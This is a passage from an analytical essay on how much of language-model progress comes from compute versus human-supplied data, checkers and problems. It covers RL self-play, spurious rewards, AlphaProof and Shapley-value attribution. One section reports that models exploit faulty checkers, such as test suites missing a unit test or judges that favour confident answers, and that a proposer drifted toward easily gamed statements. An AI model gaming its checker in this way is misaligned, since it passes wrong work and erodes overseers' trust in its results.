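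When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from such a group, but they score a wrong answer as −1, so training can still shift the model from its failed attempts towards others. This result is harder to dismiss, and it is good evidence that the narrowing comes from the usual method rather than from a limit on reinforcement learning. However, it comes from one small model, which still had to be capable of producing the solutions in its own attempts.

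New abilities may also come from combining old ones, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a solution takes five independent steps, and the base model gets each right 20% of the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 3,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is only 8%. If training on simpler problems raises each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 59% of the time. In practice this is a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training in a suitable order (a curriculum) can take a model beyond its base.

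### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so whatever produced the gain must have been in the model already.

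Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clip function. If it limits increases in a word's probability to 20%, a word with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it because no probability can exceed 1. The limit therefore restricts rare words more than common ones, so even random rewards can strengthen the model's existing habits. This Qwen model often wrote out its reasoning as computer code without running it, a style that tends to accompany correct answers. With random rewards, the share of solutions in this style rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which lack a similarly useful habit.

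Another explanation for the gains from random rewards is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to this contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a test on fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, in which only correct rewards gave lasting gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B, which improved a great deal when trained with incorrect rewards, while a Llama and an OLMo model stayed at low accuracy.

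Neither explanation is generally accepted. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third proposal, that strong models of any family can gain from random rewards, but leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models. It also reports that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, which favours memorisation as at least part of the answer. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine control, along with tests on several model families.

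The pass@k experiments need the same caution, because both sides relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models and older mathematics tests. A base model that has memorised an answer will also produce it somewhere among 256 attempts. In that case, the model still got the answer from human text, but by memorising it rather than by learning to reason.

### How much selection is needed

A language model assigns some probability to every possible text, so the claim that a solution was "already in the base model" means little unless it comes with a probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would include the right solution. Similarly, AlphaZero's untrained network could in principle have played any of the trained network's games by chance, but nobody credits the untrained network with the skill that training produced.

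The probability that the base model writes a solution also determines how much information training has to supply. If the base model writes a solution once in 256 attempts, making it nearly certain takes about log₂ 256, or 8 bits. R1-Zero's training set had fewer than 90,000 problems, so at 8 bits each they would need at most about 720,000 bits, even if nothing learned on one problem helped with another. The 5.3 million verdicts could carry several times that much. A solution that the base model would write once in 10^30 attempts needs only about 100 bits, but verdicts could not supply them directly, because every attempt would fail. The model would first need to train on easier problems or be given someone else's solution.

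In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model needed at most a few hundred attempts to solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. For these problems, human text supplied most of what was needed, and compute was used to select the right solutions. The case for crediting compute is stronger when a model builds up long solutions through many stages of training, each of which makes the next one possible. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen, but they do not show how much of the progress in the largest models came from it.

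## Where the tasks and the checkers come from

Scores under reinforcement learning level off when the set of problems is fixed, no matter how much compute a developer adds. New problems might raise that limit, and a language model can write them, so compute would supply the tasks as well as the attempts. It is harder to see how compute could also supply the checkers, and a problem is of little use for this kind of training if nobody can check the answer.

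### Setting problems of the right difficulty

In proposer-solver training, one model (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) attempts them. The two are often copies of the same model, or one model with two prompts. A checker grades the attempts, and reinforcement learning updates the solver and usually the proposer too.

Unlike the two sides in a game of Go, the proposer and solver are not opponents. If the proposer were rewarded for defeating the solver, it would soon learn to write impossible problems. Its reward therefore has to be zero for problems the solver always gets wrong or always gets right, since GRPO gets no training signal from either.

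Let p be the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a reward of 1 − p, or nothing if p is 0 or 1. R-Zero, also from 2025, uses 1 − 2|p − ½| with a deduction for repeating questions, according to the comparison of several such rewards in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025). Without the deduction, the two formulas give the following rewards for eight attempts at each problem.

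| Correct attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, which is also when a problem has the most weight in GRPO. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver almost never gets right, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875.

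### Exercises made of code

In Absolute Zero, a single model writes programming exercises and solves them. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to supply whichever part is missing:

- the output, given the program and the input;
- an input that produces the given output;
- a program, given some inputs and outputs and a short description.

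In the second kind of exercise, if the program squares a number and the output is 9, the checker accepts both 3 and −3, because it runs the program on whatever input the solver proposes. In the third kind, the solver is given only half the examples, and its program has to work on the hidden half too.

The interpreter runs every new program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives two different outputs. To keep the exercises varied, the proposer's prompt includes some earlier ones and an instruction to produce something different. The researchers supplied one starting program, which returns its input, and note that the model could have begun without it.

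Zhao and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that specialises in code. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests. The average of its two final scores was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. That lead depends on the programming scores, because a model trained on 57,000 collected problems did better in mathematics, averaging 41.6%.

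The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the reinforcement learning stage. The model had already trained on a great deal of human text and code, people wrote the Python interpreter, and the researchers chose the three kinds of exercise. The gain also depended heavily on the starting model. The method added 5.7 points to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 13.2 to a 14-billion-parameter one, but only 3.2 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which gained 4.5 when trained on collected problems instead. Random rewards also raised the mathematics scores of a Qwen2.5 model, so some of Absolute Zero's gain in mathematics may have little to do with the content of the exercises.

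### Proofs instead of tests

Most automatic checkers for code use unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected result, so a faulty program can pass if the tests miss the fault. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses formal verification instead. The proposer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust together with a proof, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

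The team started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 274 specifications derived from human-written problems. The solver learned much as in STaR. In each round it made ten attempts at each specification, and the team kept at most one verified program per specification for training. The team prompted the proposer without training it, showing it a dozen problems labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible for the current solver and asking for a new one at a given level. This controlled difficulty only loosely, as the solver's average pass rate was 55% on problems meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

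The table gives the share of problems solved in a single attempt on two sets of specifications that the team did not use in training.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone (AlphaVerus) | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on the original specifications | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Training on original and generated specifications | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| The same, without verifying solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

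Without the verifier, the extra problems barely improved the model on one test and made it worse on the other. With it, more compute kept helping. When the proposer wrote 32,000 specifications per round instead of 4,000, the score on the original 274 rose from 59.5% to 74.3%. Spreading 1,000 generated specifications over five rounds instead of one raised the score from 21.0% to 42.3%, because each round could use a better solver.

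The paper's headline gain of up to 9.6 times is less representative. It comes from an experiment where both methods practised on the 78 MBPP specifications themselves, and the baseline performed worse than AlphaVerus after ordinary training.

Verus can reject a correct program if it cannot verify the proof, so Wilf and colleagues trained only on accepted programs and never penalised rejected ones. A more serious limitation is that Verus checks a program only against its specification, which may not describe what people want. For example, if the specification requires only that the output list be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

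### A third role that judges the problems

A problem can have the right difficulty and still teach the solver nothing useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that such problems are why earlier proposer-solver methods stop improving in long runs. They added a third role, a Guide, which scores the quality of the proposer's problems, and tested the method on theorem proving in Lean.

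Their goal was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed problems. These came mostly from a collection of school, competition and university mathematics that software had translated into Lean. The team had removed easy problems and those that other models had disproved or judged unprovable. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters already trained to write Lean proofs, served as Solver, Conjecturer (the proposer) and Guide. Each round has four steps:

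1. For every problem that the Solver has never solved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related one.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at each original and each new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores the new problems.
4. The Solver trains on its correct proofs, except for problems that it solved in more than half of its attempts. The Conjecturer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the Guide's score.

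The difficulty part of the reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. It is zero for problems that the Solver never solved and for the easiest 30% in each round. The Guide's score is

G = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the unsolved problem runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement contains unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, G is 0.

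Suppose the Solver proves a new statement in two of eight attempts, so 1 − s is 0.75. If the Guide gives the statement 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, G is 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5, before the team rescales the rewards in each round. An equally difficult statement whose conclusion is a jumble of unrelated alternatives gets a reward of 0.

To estimate the limits of the method, Bailey and colleagues fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve as Khatri and colleagues. With all three roles, the fitted curve levels off at 67.1% of problems solved at least once. They say this ceiling is 7% higher than that of their best method without generated problems. They don't specify whether they mean percentage points, so the lower ceiling could be about 60% or about 63%. The ordinary method never solved 1,346 of the problems in 4 million outputs. The new method solved almost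 10% of these, but it had 8 million outputs.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover could solve in four attempts each. The comparison is lopsided because by then the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and had been training on the same set throughout. The result shows how far a small model can get on a fixed list of problems with enough compute, but it doesn't show that the small model had become the better prover in general.

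Without the Guide, the Conjecturer drifted into convoluted statements. More than 80% of its problems ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Adding alternatives is probably an easy way to adjust difficulty, since the Solver needs to prove only one but has to find one it can prove. The Solver could prove far more of these problems, but it made less progress on the original ones.

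Despite the strange statements, the fitted ceiling fell only from 67.1% to 65.5% without the Guide, and it varies by about 1.1% when the team drops half of the data at random. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run, so the benefit is probably real but modest.

Removing the human-written problems did more harm. In another experiment, the Conjecturer had no Guide and had to invent theorems without seeing the unsolved problems. It wrote many of suitable difficulty, but the Solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing the Guide alone had done little harm, so the missing problems are the likely cause. The Guide also depended on people, because the researchers wrote its scoring rules after a long test run in which they read the generated problems and looked for flaws.

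The solver can also cause the proposer to fail. When Bailey and colleagues trained the Solver with a method similar to GRPO, its output became so uniform that it solved most problems either every time or never. The Conjecturer then got almost no reward and could not learn, and the Solver reached the same ceiling as it did without generated problems.

### A few human examples

Yu and colleagues also found that limited human data can keep a proposer from drifting. They compared R-Zero, which uses no collected questions, with their own method, R-Few. R-Few shows the proposer up to five human examples at a time and trains the solver on human and generated questions of medium difficulty. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 web questions. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

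| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | All of WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

The larger model did as well when trained on about 11,600 human questions plus generated ones as it did when trained on 232,000 human questions. The smaller model did worse with the mix, perhaps because it wrote worse questions. R-Zero, which used no collected questions, achieved most of the improvement over the starting model, but its scores stopped rising earlier in training than R-Few's.

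### Eighty million statements from one million problems

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and self-play can reach all other positions from there. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that mathematics has no such starting position. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, therefore needed a large and varied supply of statements to prove. People have written few problems in Lean but many in ordinary language, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate those into Lean. It turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements.

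Many translations presumably differ from the original problem, and some turn a true statement into a false one. AlphaProof can learn from these too, because it randomly tries to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean can check either kind of proof. An accurate translation matters only when the goal is to solve the original problem, as at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for which experts translated the problems by hand.

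Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof combines a neural network with a tree search, but it searches over proof steps instead of moves. Its network has 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek had failed to make such a search work for ordinary written reasoning. Lean makes the search easier because it defines the steps and shows what remains to be proved after each one. The main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

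For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants of the problem, such as simplified or generalised versions, and trains on them before trying again. On past IMO problems other than geometry, it solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of this extra training per problem. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems after two to three days of this training on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together the two scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

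Compute multiplied the number of problems by 80, but people had written the first million. Before reinforcement learning began, Hubert and colleagues pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it on 300,000 steps from proofs in Mathlib, a library written by Lean's users. This gave the network a basic command of Lean.

### Problem generators written by hand

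A person can also write a program that generates problems, so a model doesn't have to invent them. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 "environments" by hand, each with one program that generates problems and another that marks the answers. The sorting environment, for example, picks random numbers for the model to sort and compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program.

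Every environment has adjustable difficulty, set for example by the length of the list to sort. Training starts at the lowest level. Once the model gets at least 90% of its answers right at the hardest current level, the system adds a harder one, and drops the easiest levels as the range grows. The levels have no upper limit, so the problems don't run out as they would in a fixed set.

The team tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Training in the 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with its original problems added only 0.49 points, even though it used more than three times as much compute. Much of the apparent limit therefore came from the problems rather than the model.

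Training on more environments also improved results on 50 environments that the team had held back for testing. An environment's author has to supply each new kind of task, because an environment that generates sorting problems can produce any number of them but never a Sudoku.

### Kinds of checker

Checkers differ in how much each verdict costs and how far a developer can trust it. The table gives a rough comparison.

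| Checker | Cost of one verdict | What a pass establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Almost nothing | The player won | Few tasks are games |
| Proof assistant | Up to minutes of computing | The statement follows from the axioms | The statement may not be the intended one |
| Unit tests | Usually seconds of computing | The program works on the tested inputs | Untested inputs |
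| Answer key | Almost nothing | The final answer matches | Lucky guesses and errors in the key |
| Model judge | One or more model outputs | A model accepted the answer | Mistakes that judge and solver share |
| Human judgement | Minutes or hours of a person's time | A person accepted the answer | Inconsistent and easily misled |
| Physical experiment | Hours to years, and equipment | What happened under the test conditions | Slow, with errors of measurement |

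The computing used to check an answer doesn't include the work of making the checker. An answer key takes almost no computing to use, but somebody has to solve the problems first. Even checking proofs with Lean can take a lot of computing at scale. Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 200 seconds to check each proof and ran as many as 128 groups of processors to keep up with the 64 GPUs generating the proofs.

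Models can write unit tests and answer keys, so compute can, in a sense, produce these checkers. But if a model makes the same mistake about a problem in both the test and the solution, the wrong solution will pass. A proof assistant doesn't have this weakness once the statement to be proved is fixed, because its result doesn't depend on a model's output being correct.

### When checking is easier than solving

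Training a model on problems it makes itself works only if the model, or its checker, can verify more than the model can solve. If checking an answer is as hard as finding it, the checker's feedback can't improve the model. This difference is now often called the generation-verification gap, and Wilf and colleagues cite 2024 work by Song and co-authors for it.

Some problems are easier to check than to solve. A program can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, which takes far less work than solving the puzzle. The author of a problem can also start from the answer. In one of the RLVE environments, the program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so the program never has to solve an integral itself. In the sorting environment, checking is easier because the checker can run a sorting program, while the model has to work without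 one.

R-Zero has no outside checker and treats the solver's most common answer to a question as correct. Suppose the solver gives the right answer 60% of the time. The most common answer among a hundred attempts will then nearly always be right. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be the most common. R-Zero's reward makes this worse, because it is highest for questions on which only half of the attempts agree with the most common answer.

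Checkers do not have to be perfect. Bailey and colleagues point out that people learn from problems they set themselves, despite sometimes misjudging their own solutions. A checker's usefulness depends on how much more often it accepts right answers than wrong ones, as with the filters for generated text.

Reinforcement learning makes a checker's errors more harmful, however, because the solver trains on whatever passes. If some wrong answers pass reliably, training makes them more common, so a checker that was accurate on the model's early attempts may be much less accurate on later ones. Models exploit many kinds of faulty checkers this way, from test suites that lack a unit test to judges that prefer confident answers. The Conjecturer's lists of alternatives show the same problem in a proposer. Lean's verdicts were all correct, but the reward measured difficulty rather than the usefulness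 the researchers wanted.

### What people still supply

Collecting problems can be expensive even when much of the work is automatic. Zeng and colleagues estimate that building DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.30 and more than one GPU-hour per problem. DeepSeek used fewer GPU-hours, 101,000, to train R1-Zero, though the chips may not be comparable. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, training in the 400 environments gave results about 2 percentage points better than training on DeepMath-103K. They consider the environments much better value, but that depends on how one prices the researchers' time.

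Specialised subjects also need experts. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the datasets earlier teams used to train models for optimisation modelling. This means turning a planning problem, such as how to route deliveries, into equations that software can solve. One dataset of 32,000 examples took eight experts and GPT-4 to make, and another of about 30,000 took twelve experts and GPT-4.

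Their own system, OPT-Zero, uses no such examples. The proposer writes a planning problem in words, together with its equations and code, and the solver receives only the words. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, calculates the best solution to the proposer's equations, which serves as the answer key. Jiang and colleagues report that OPT-Zero matches methods trained on the expert datasets. The weak point is that Gurobi can't check whether the words and the equations describe the same problem. If they don't, the system marks a correct answer to the written problem wrong.

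In mathematics, programming and optimisation, developers can train models without a human solution to each problem, and models can write most of the problem statements. People still supply the text for pretraining and nearly all of the dependable checkers. They also decide which problems are worth solving, by giving the Conjecturer a list of targets, showing R-Few's proposer some good questions or choosing which 400 environments to build.

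A software checker needs human work mainly when somebody writes it. Lean was built for mathematicians, and it can now mark millions of machine-written proofs with no further effort from its developers, so the human work behind each training example shrinks as compute grows. Human judges and laboratories have to do new work for every verdict. On tasks that depend on them, an AI developer with ten times the compute can generate ten times as many attempts, but most will go unmarked unless it also pays for more judges or experiments.

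## What it means to divide credit between two inputs

In every conversion described so far, compute produced the examples and people supplied something else, such as rules, text or a checker. Saying how much each contributed to the result requires a definition of "how much", which is hard to give even when a developer collects all the data and generates none. Courts have the same difficulty when two people cause an injury and a judge must divide the damages. In *Causal Comparisons* (*Fordham Law Review*), Strassfeld considers the several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another.

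### Four meanings of "how much"

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer trains four models and gives them all the same test.

| | Little data | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Little compute | 20 | 25 |
| More compute | 30 | 60 |

The developer has moved from the model that scored 20 to the one that scored 60. How much of the 40-point gain was due to compute?

For a developer with money to spend, the useful quantity is the marginal effect, or how much a little more of one input would add. This depends on how much of each input the developer already has. The extra compute adds 10 points when data is scarce and 35 when it is plentiful. Sevilla's claim that compute was the "taut" constraint is about marginal effects.

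Another way to assign credit is to remove an input and measure the loss. Removing the extra compute lowers the best model's score by 35 points, and removing the extra data lowers it by 30. Those losses add up to 65 points, although the whole gain was only 40. Removing all the compute or all the data leaves no model, so by this test each input deserves all the credit.

A historian of AI usually wants to divide a change over time into shares that add up to 100%. Here the extra compute alone adds 10 points and the extra data alone adds 5. The other 25 points of the gain appear only when both are present. This is called an interaction: the effect of one input depends on how much of the other there is. Compute therefore gets credit for 10 points, or 25% of the gain, if the historian counts it first, and 35 points, or 88%, if the historian counts data first.

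The Shapley value averages over the possible orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of cooperating players earns. For compute and data it is

φ_compute = ½[v(compute) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(data)]

where v is the score with the extra inputs named in brackets. Compute gets (10 + 35)/2, or 22.5 points, and data gets 17.5, so the shares are 56% and 44%. With three inputs there are six orders to average over, and with four there are 24.

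*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the method to financial forecasts, explains why averaging over the orders is appealing. Every order divides the whole difference exactly, but how a single order splits the interaction depends on which order somebody chose. Averaging removes that choice. In the example, it gives each input half of the 25 shared points. This is a reasonable convention, but the four scores don't show that compute actually produced 12.5 of those points.

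### Bricks, mortar and forces

The biologist Richard Lewontin made the classic case against such divisions in a dispute about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), he imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd. Both men are necessary, but there is no fact about what percentage of the wall each built.

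Biologists had tried to avoid this problem by dividing up variation instead. They asked how much of the difference in height across a population went with differences in genes, rather than how much of one person's height came from genes. Lewontin replied that this answers a different question, and that the answer holds only for the population sampled. If everybody in a population has nearly the same genes, genes will explain little of the variation, however strongly they affect height. A trait with a heritability of 100% can still change completely when the environment changes.

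Lewontin's evidence included an experiment that raised fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome at three temperatures and recorded how many survived. Many of the survival curves crossed, so one chromosome could do better than another at one temperature and worse at a different one. An average effect of genes, calculated over the temperatures a population happens to experience, would hide this. Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, which is the whole table of outcomes for each combination of genes and environment, and to stop looking for "better methods of estimating useless quantities".

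He allowed one exception. If the effects simply add, as they do with two bricklayers, a change in environment has the same effect on every genotype, and the shares of a change no longer depend on the population's particular mix.

Physics has a stronger kind of separation, which the philosopher Elliott Sober discusses in his 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility*. It makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because we can calculate what each would do by itself and add the results. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces are in the same units.

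Training a language model has no such laws. It produces nothing without both compute and data. The Chinchilla law adds a penalty for too few parameters to a penalty for too little text, but each penalty describes what remains when the other resource is infinite, not when it is absent. The law can divide an improvement between parameters and tokens, but it gives no meaning to the claim that half of a model's ability comes from data.

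### Dividing one reduction in loss

A scaling law is roughly what Lewontin asked for, since it gives the outcome for every combination of inputs. So we can use it to see how much a division depends on the way somebody sets it up. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, has a predicted loss of

1.8172 + 0.3572 + 0.3557 = 2.530

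and one with ten times as many of both has a loss of

1.8172 + 0.1603 + 0.1532 = 2.131

The loss falls by 0.399. Parameters account for 0.197 of this, or 49.3%, and tokens for 0.202, or 50.7%. The split is the same whichever input is changed first, because the law is additive.

The two inputs can also be defined as compute and tokens. By the rule C = 6ND, compute rises a hundredfold, from 1.2 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and tokens rise tenfold. Each combination of compute and tokens determines the model's size.

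| | 20 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.530 (1 billion parameters) | 2.766 (0.1 billion parameters) |
| 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.245 (100 billion parameters) | 2.131 (10 billion parameters) |

If compute comes first, it lowers the loss by 0.285, and the tokens then lower it by another 0.114. If tokens come first, they raise the loss by 0.236, because processing ten times as much text with the same compute forces the developer to use a model a tenth of the size. Compute then lowers the loss by 0.635. Averaging the two orders gives compute a Shapley share of 115.2% and tokens a share of −15.2%.

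Data seems to have held the model back only because the calculation assumes that a developer on the smaller budget would use all 200 billion tokens, which no sensible developer would do. If "tokens" instead means the text a developer has, some of which can go unused, the best choice on that budget is to use about 21.3 billion. The loss then stays at about 2.530 instead of rising to 2.766. Extra text now gets almost no credit when it is added first and 0.114 when it is added second, and its share becomes 14.3%.

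One can do the same to model size by taking compute and parameters as the inputs, which together determine the number of tokens. On the small compute budget, a model ten times larger is trained on only 2 billion tokens, which raises the loss to 2.803.

| What counts as an input | Shapley shares |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens used | Parameters 49.3%, tokens 50.7% |
| Compute and tokens used | Compute 115.2%, tokens −15.2% |
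| Compute and tokens available | Compute 85.7%, tokens 14.3% |
| Compute and parameters | Compute 120.5%, parameters −20.5% |

The same two models appear in every row, under the same law, but the results differ because "more tokens" means something different in each row. When the model's size stays fixed, training on ten times the tokens also takes ten times the compute, so the 50.7% includes the benefit of that compute. If compute stays fixed instead, using more tokens requires a smaller model. The decimals reflect exact arithmetic but don't indicate accuracy, since the constants are uncertain and a 100-billion-parameter model lies well outside the range of the original experiments.

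The marginal effect changes in the same way. Starting from the smaller model, 1% more tokens lowers the loss by about 0.0013 if the number of parameters stays the same. If compute stays the same, the loss falls by only about 0.00005, because 20 tokens per parameter is already close to the best ratio. Shifting a little more of a well-divided budget towards data always gains almost nothing, so the small gain doesn't show that the data is worth almost nothing.

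The split also depends on which outcome is measured. Many researchers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and on that scale the effects of parameters and tokens no longer add. Parameters get 54% of the improvement in perplexity if they are increased first and 44% if they are increased second. Even for the loss, additivity is an assumption of the Chinchilla law. If the coupled formula in *Skaling* is more accurate, the split in the first row of the table also depends on the order.

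Listing more inputs also changes how credit is divided. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), a paper on paying contributors to a dataset, considers the case where somebody adds an exact copy of the data. The copy adds nothing to the model, but the standard Shapley value gives the original and the copy half the credit each, because it gives equal weight to both orders in which they could be added. The paper proposes allowing only orders in which derived data comes after its source. That seems sensible, but it requires knowing how people made the data, which the Shapley formula does not include.

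### Compute and algorithms in language models

The best-known attempt to divide the credit for real language models is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard tests of text prediction. To these they fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which parameters and data both become more effective over time:

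L = A/(N·e^(aT))^α + B/(D·e^(bT))^β

T is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. They left out the constant E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14 months.

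Extrapolating this from 2014 to 2023 makes better algorithms equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold, so its share of the combined growth is about 58% on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values with four inputs: parameters, data and the efficiency of each. The table gives some of their results, with the two kinds of efficiency added together as "algorithms". RNNs (recurrent neural networks) and LSTMs are the designs that came before the transformer.

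| Change | Parameters | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% |

The paper's main result is that 60% to 95% of the gains came from compute and 5% to 40% from algorithms. These ranges cover different pairs of models, not the uncertainty about one pair. More importantly for the old dispute over compute and data, the compute share adds together the contributions of parameters and data, so the result doesn't show that compute mattered more than data. For the step from the transformer to GPT-2, almost half of the 95% credited to compute came from data.

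Ho and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish better data from algorithms that make better use of it, so it credits better data to algorithms, even though it credits more data to compute. An earlier study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu treated data as a separate input and, as Ho and colleagues report, gave 25–70% of the credit to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data. Those figures can't be compared with the language results unless data is counted the same way in both.

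Another difficulty is that nobody measured "algorithms"; the formula contains only the date. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for blurring a similar distinction. An effect associated with a location does not show that any particular measurable factor there, such as soil or temperature, is responsible. Likewise, an effect associated with the year 2019 does not show that any particular invention is responsible. The date's effect was also hard to separate from the effect of model size, because larger models and better methods arrived together.

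*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) has the same kind of remainder. It measured how quickly professionals such as consultants and data analysts completed tasks with the help of different models. It attributes about 56% of the time saved to growth in training compute and the other 44% to algorithms, although the 44% also includes users' growing skill with the models. The paper compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the economic growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

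Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the remainder is data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers this possible. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), tests the idea by pairing model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. This is a much better method than fitting a trend to dates, because it includes combinations that never occurred, such as an old model with new data. Patel and Han still warn against reading their result as proof that the work on models mattered little.

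Beren's remarks on reinforcement learning show that when two inputs interact, we can't always credit the gain to one or the other. New algorithms helped make reinforcement learning work, but so did better pretraining data, which made the starting models good enough to earn some reward. R1-Zero needed both the algorithms and the data.

### Algorithms whose value grows with compute

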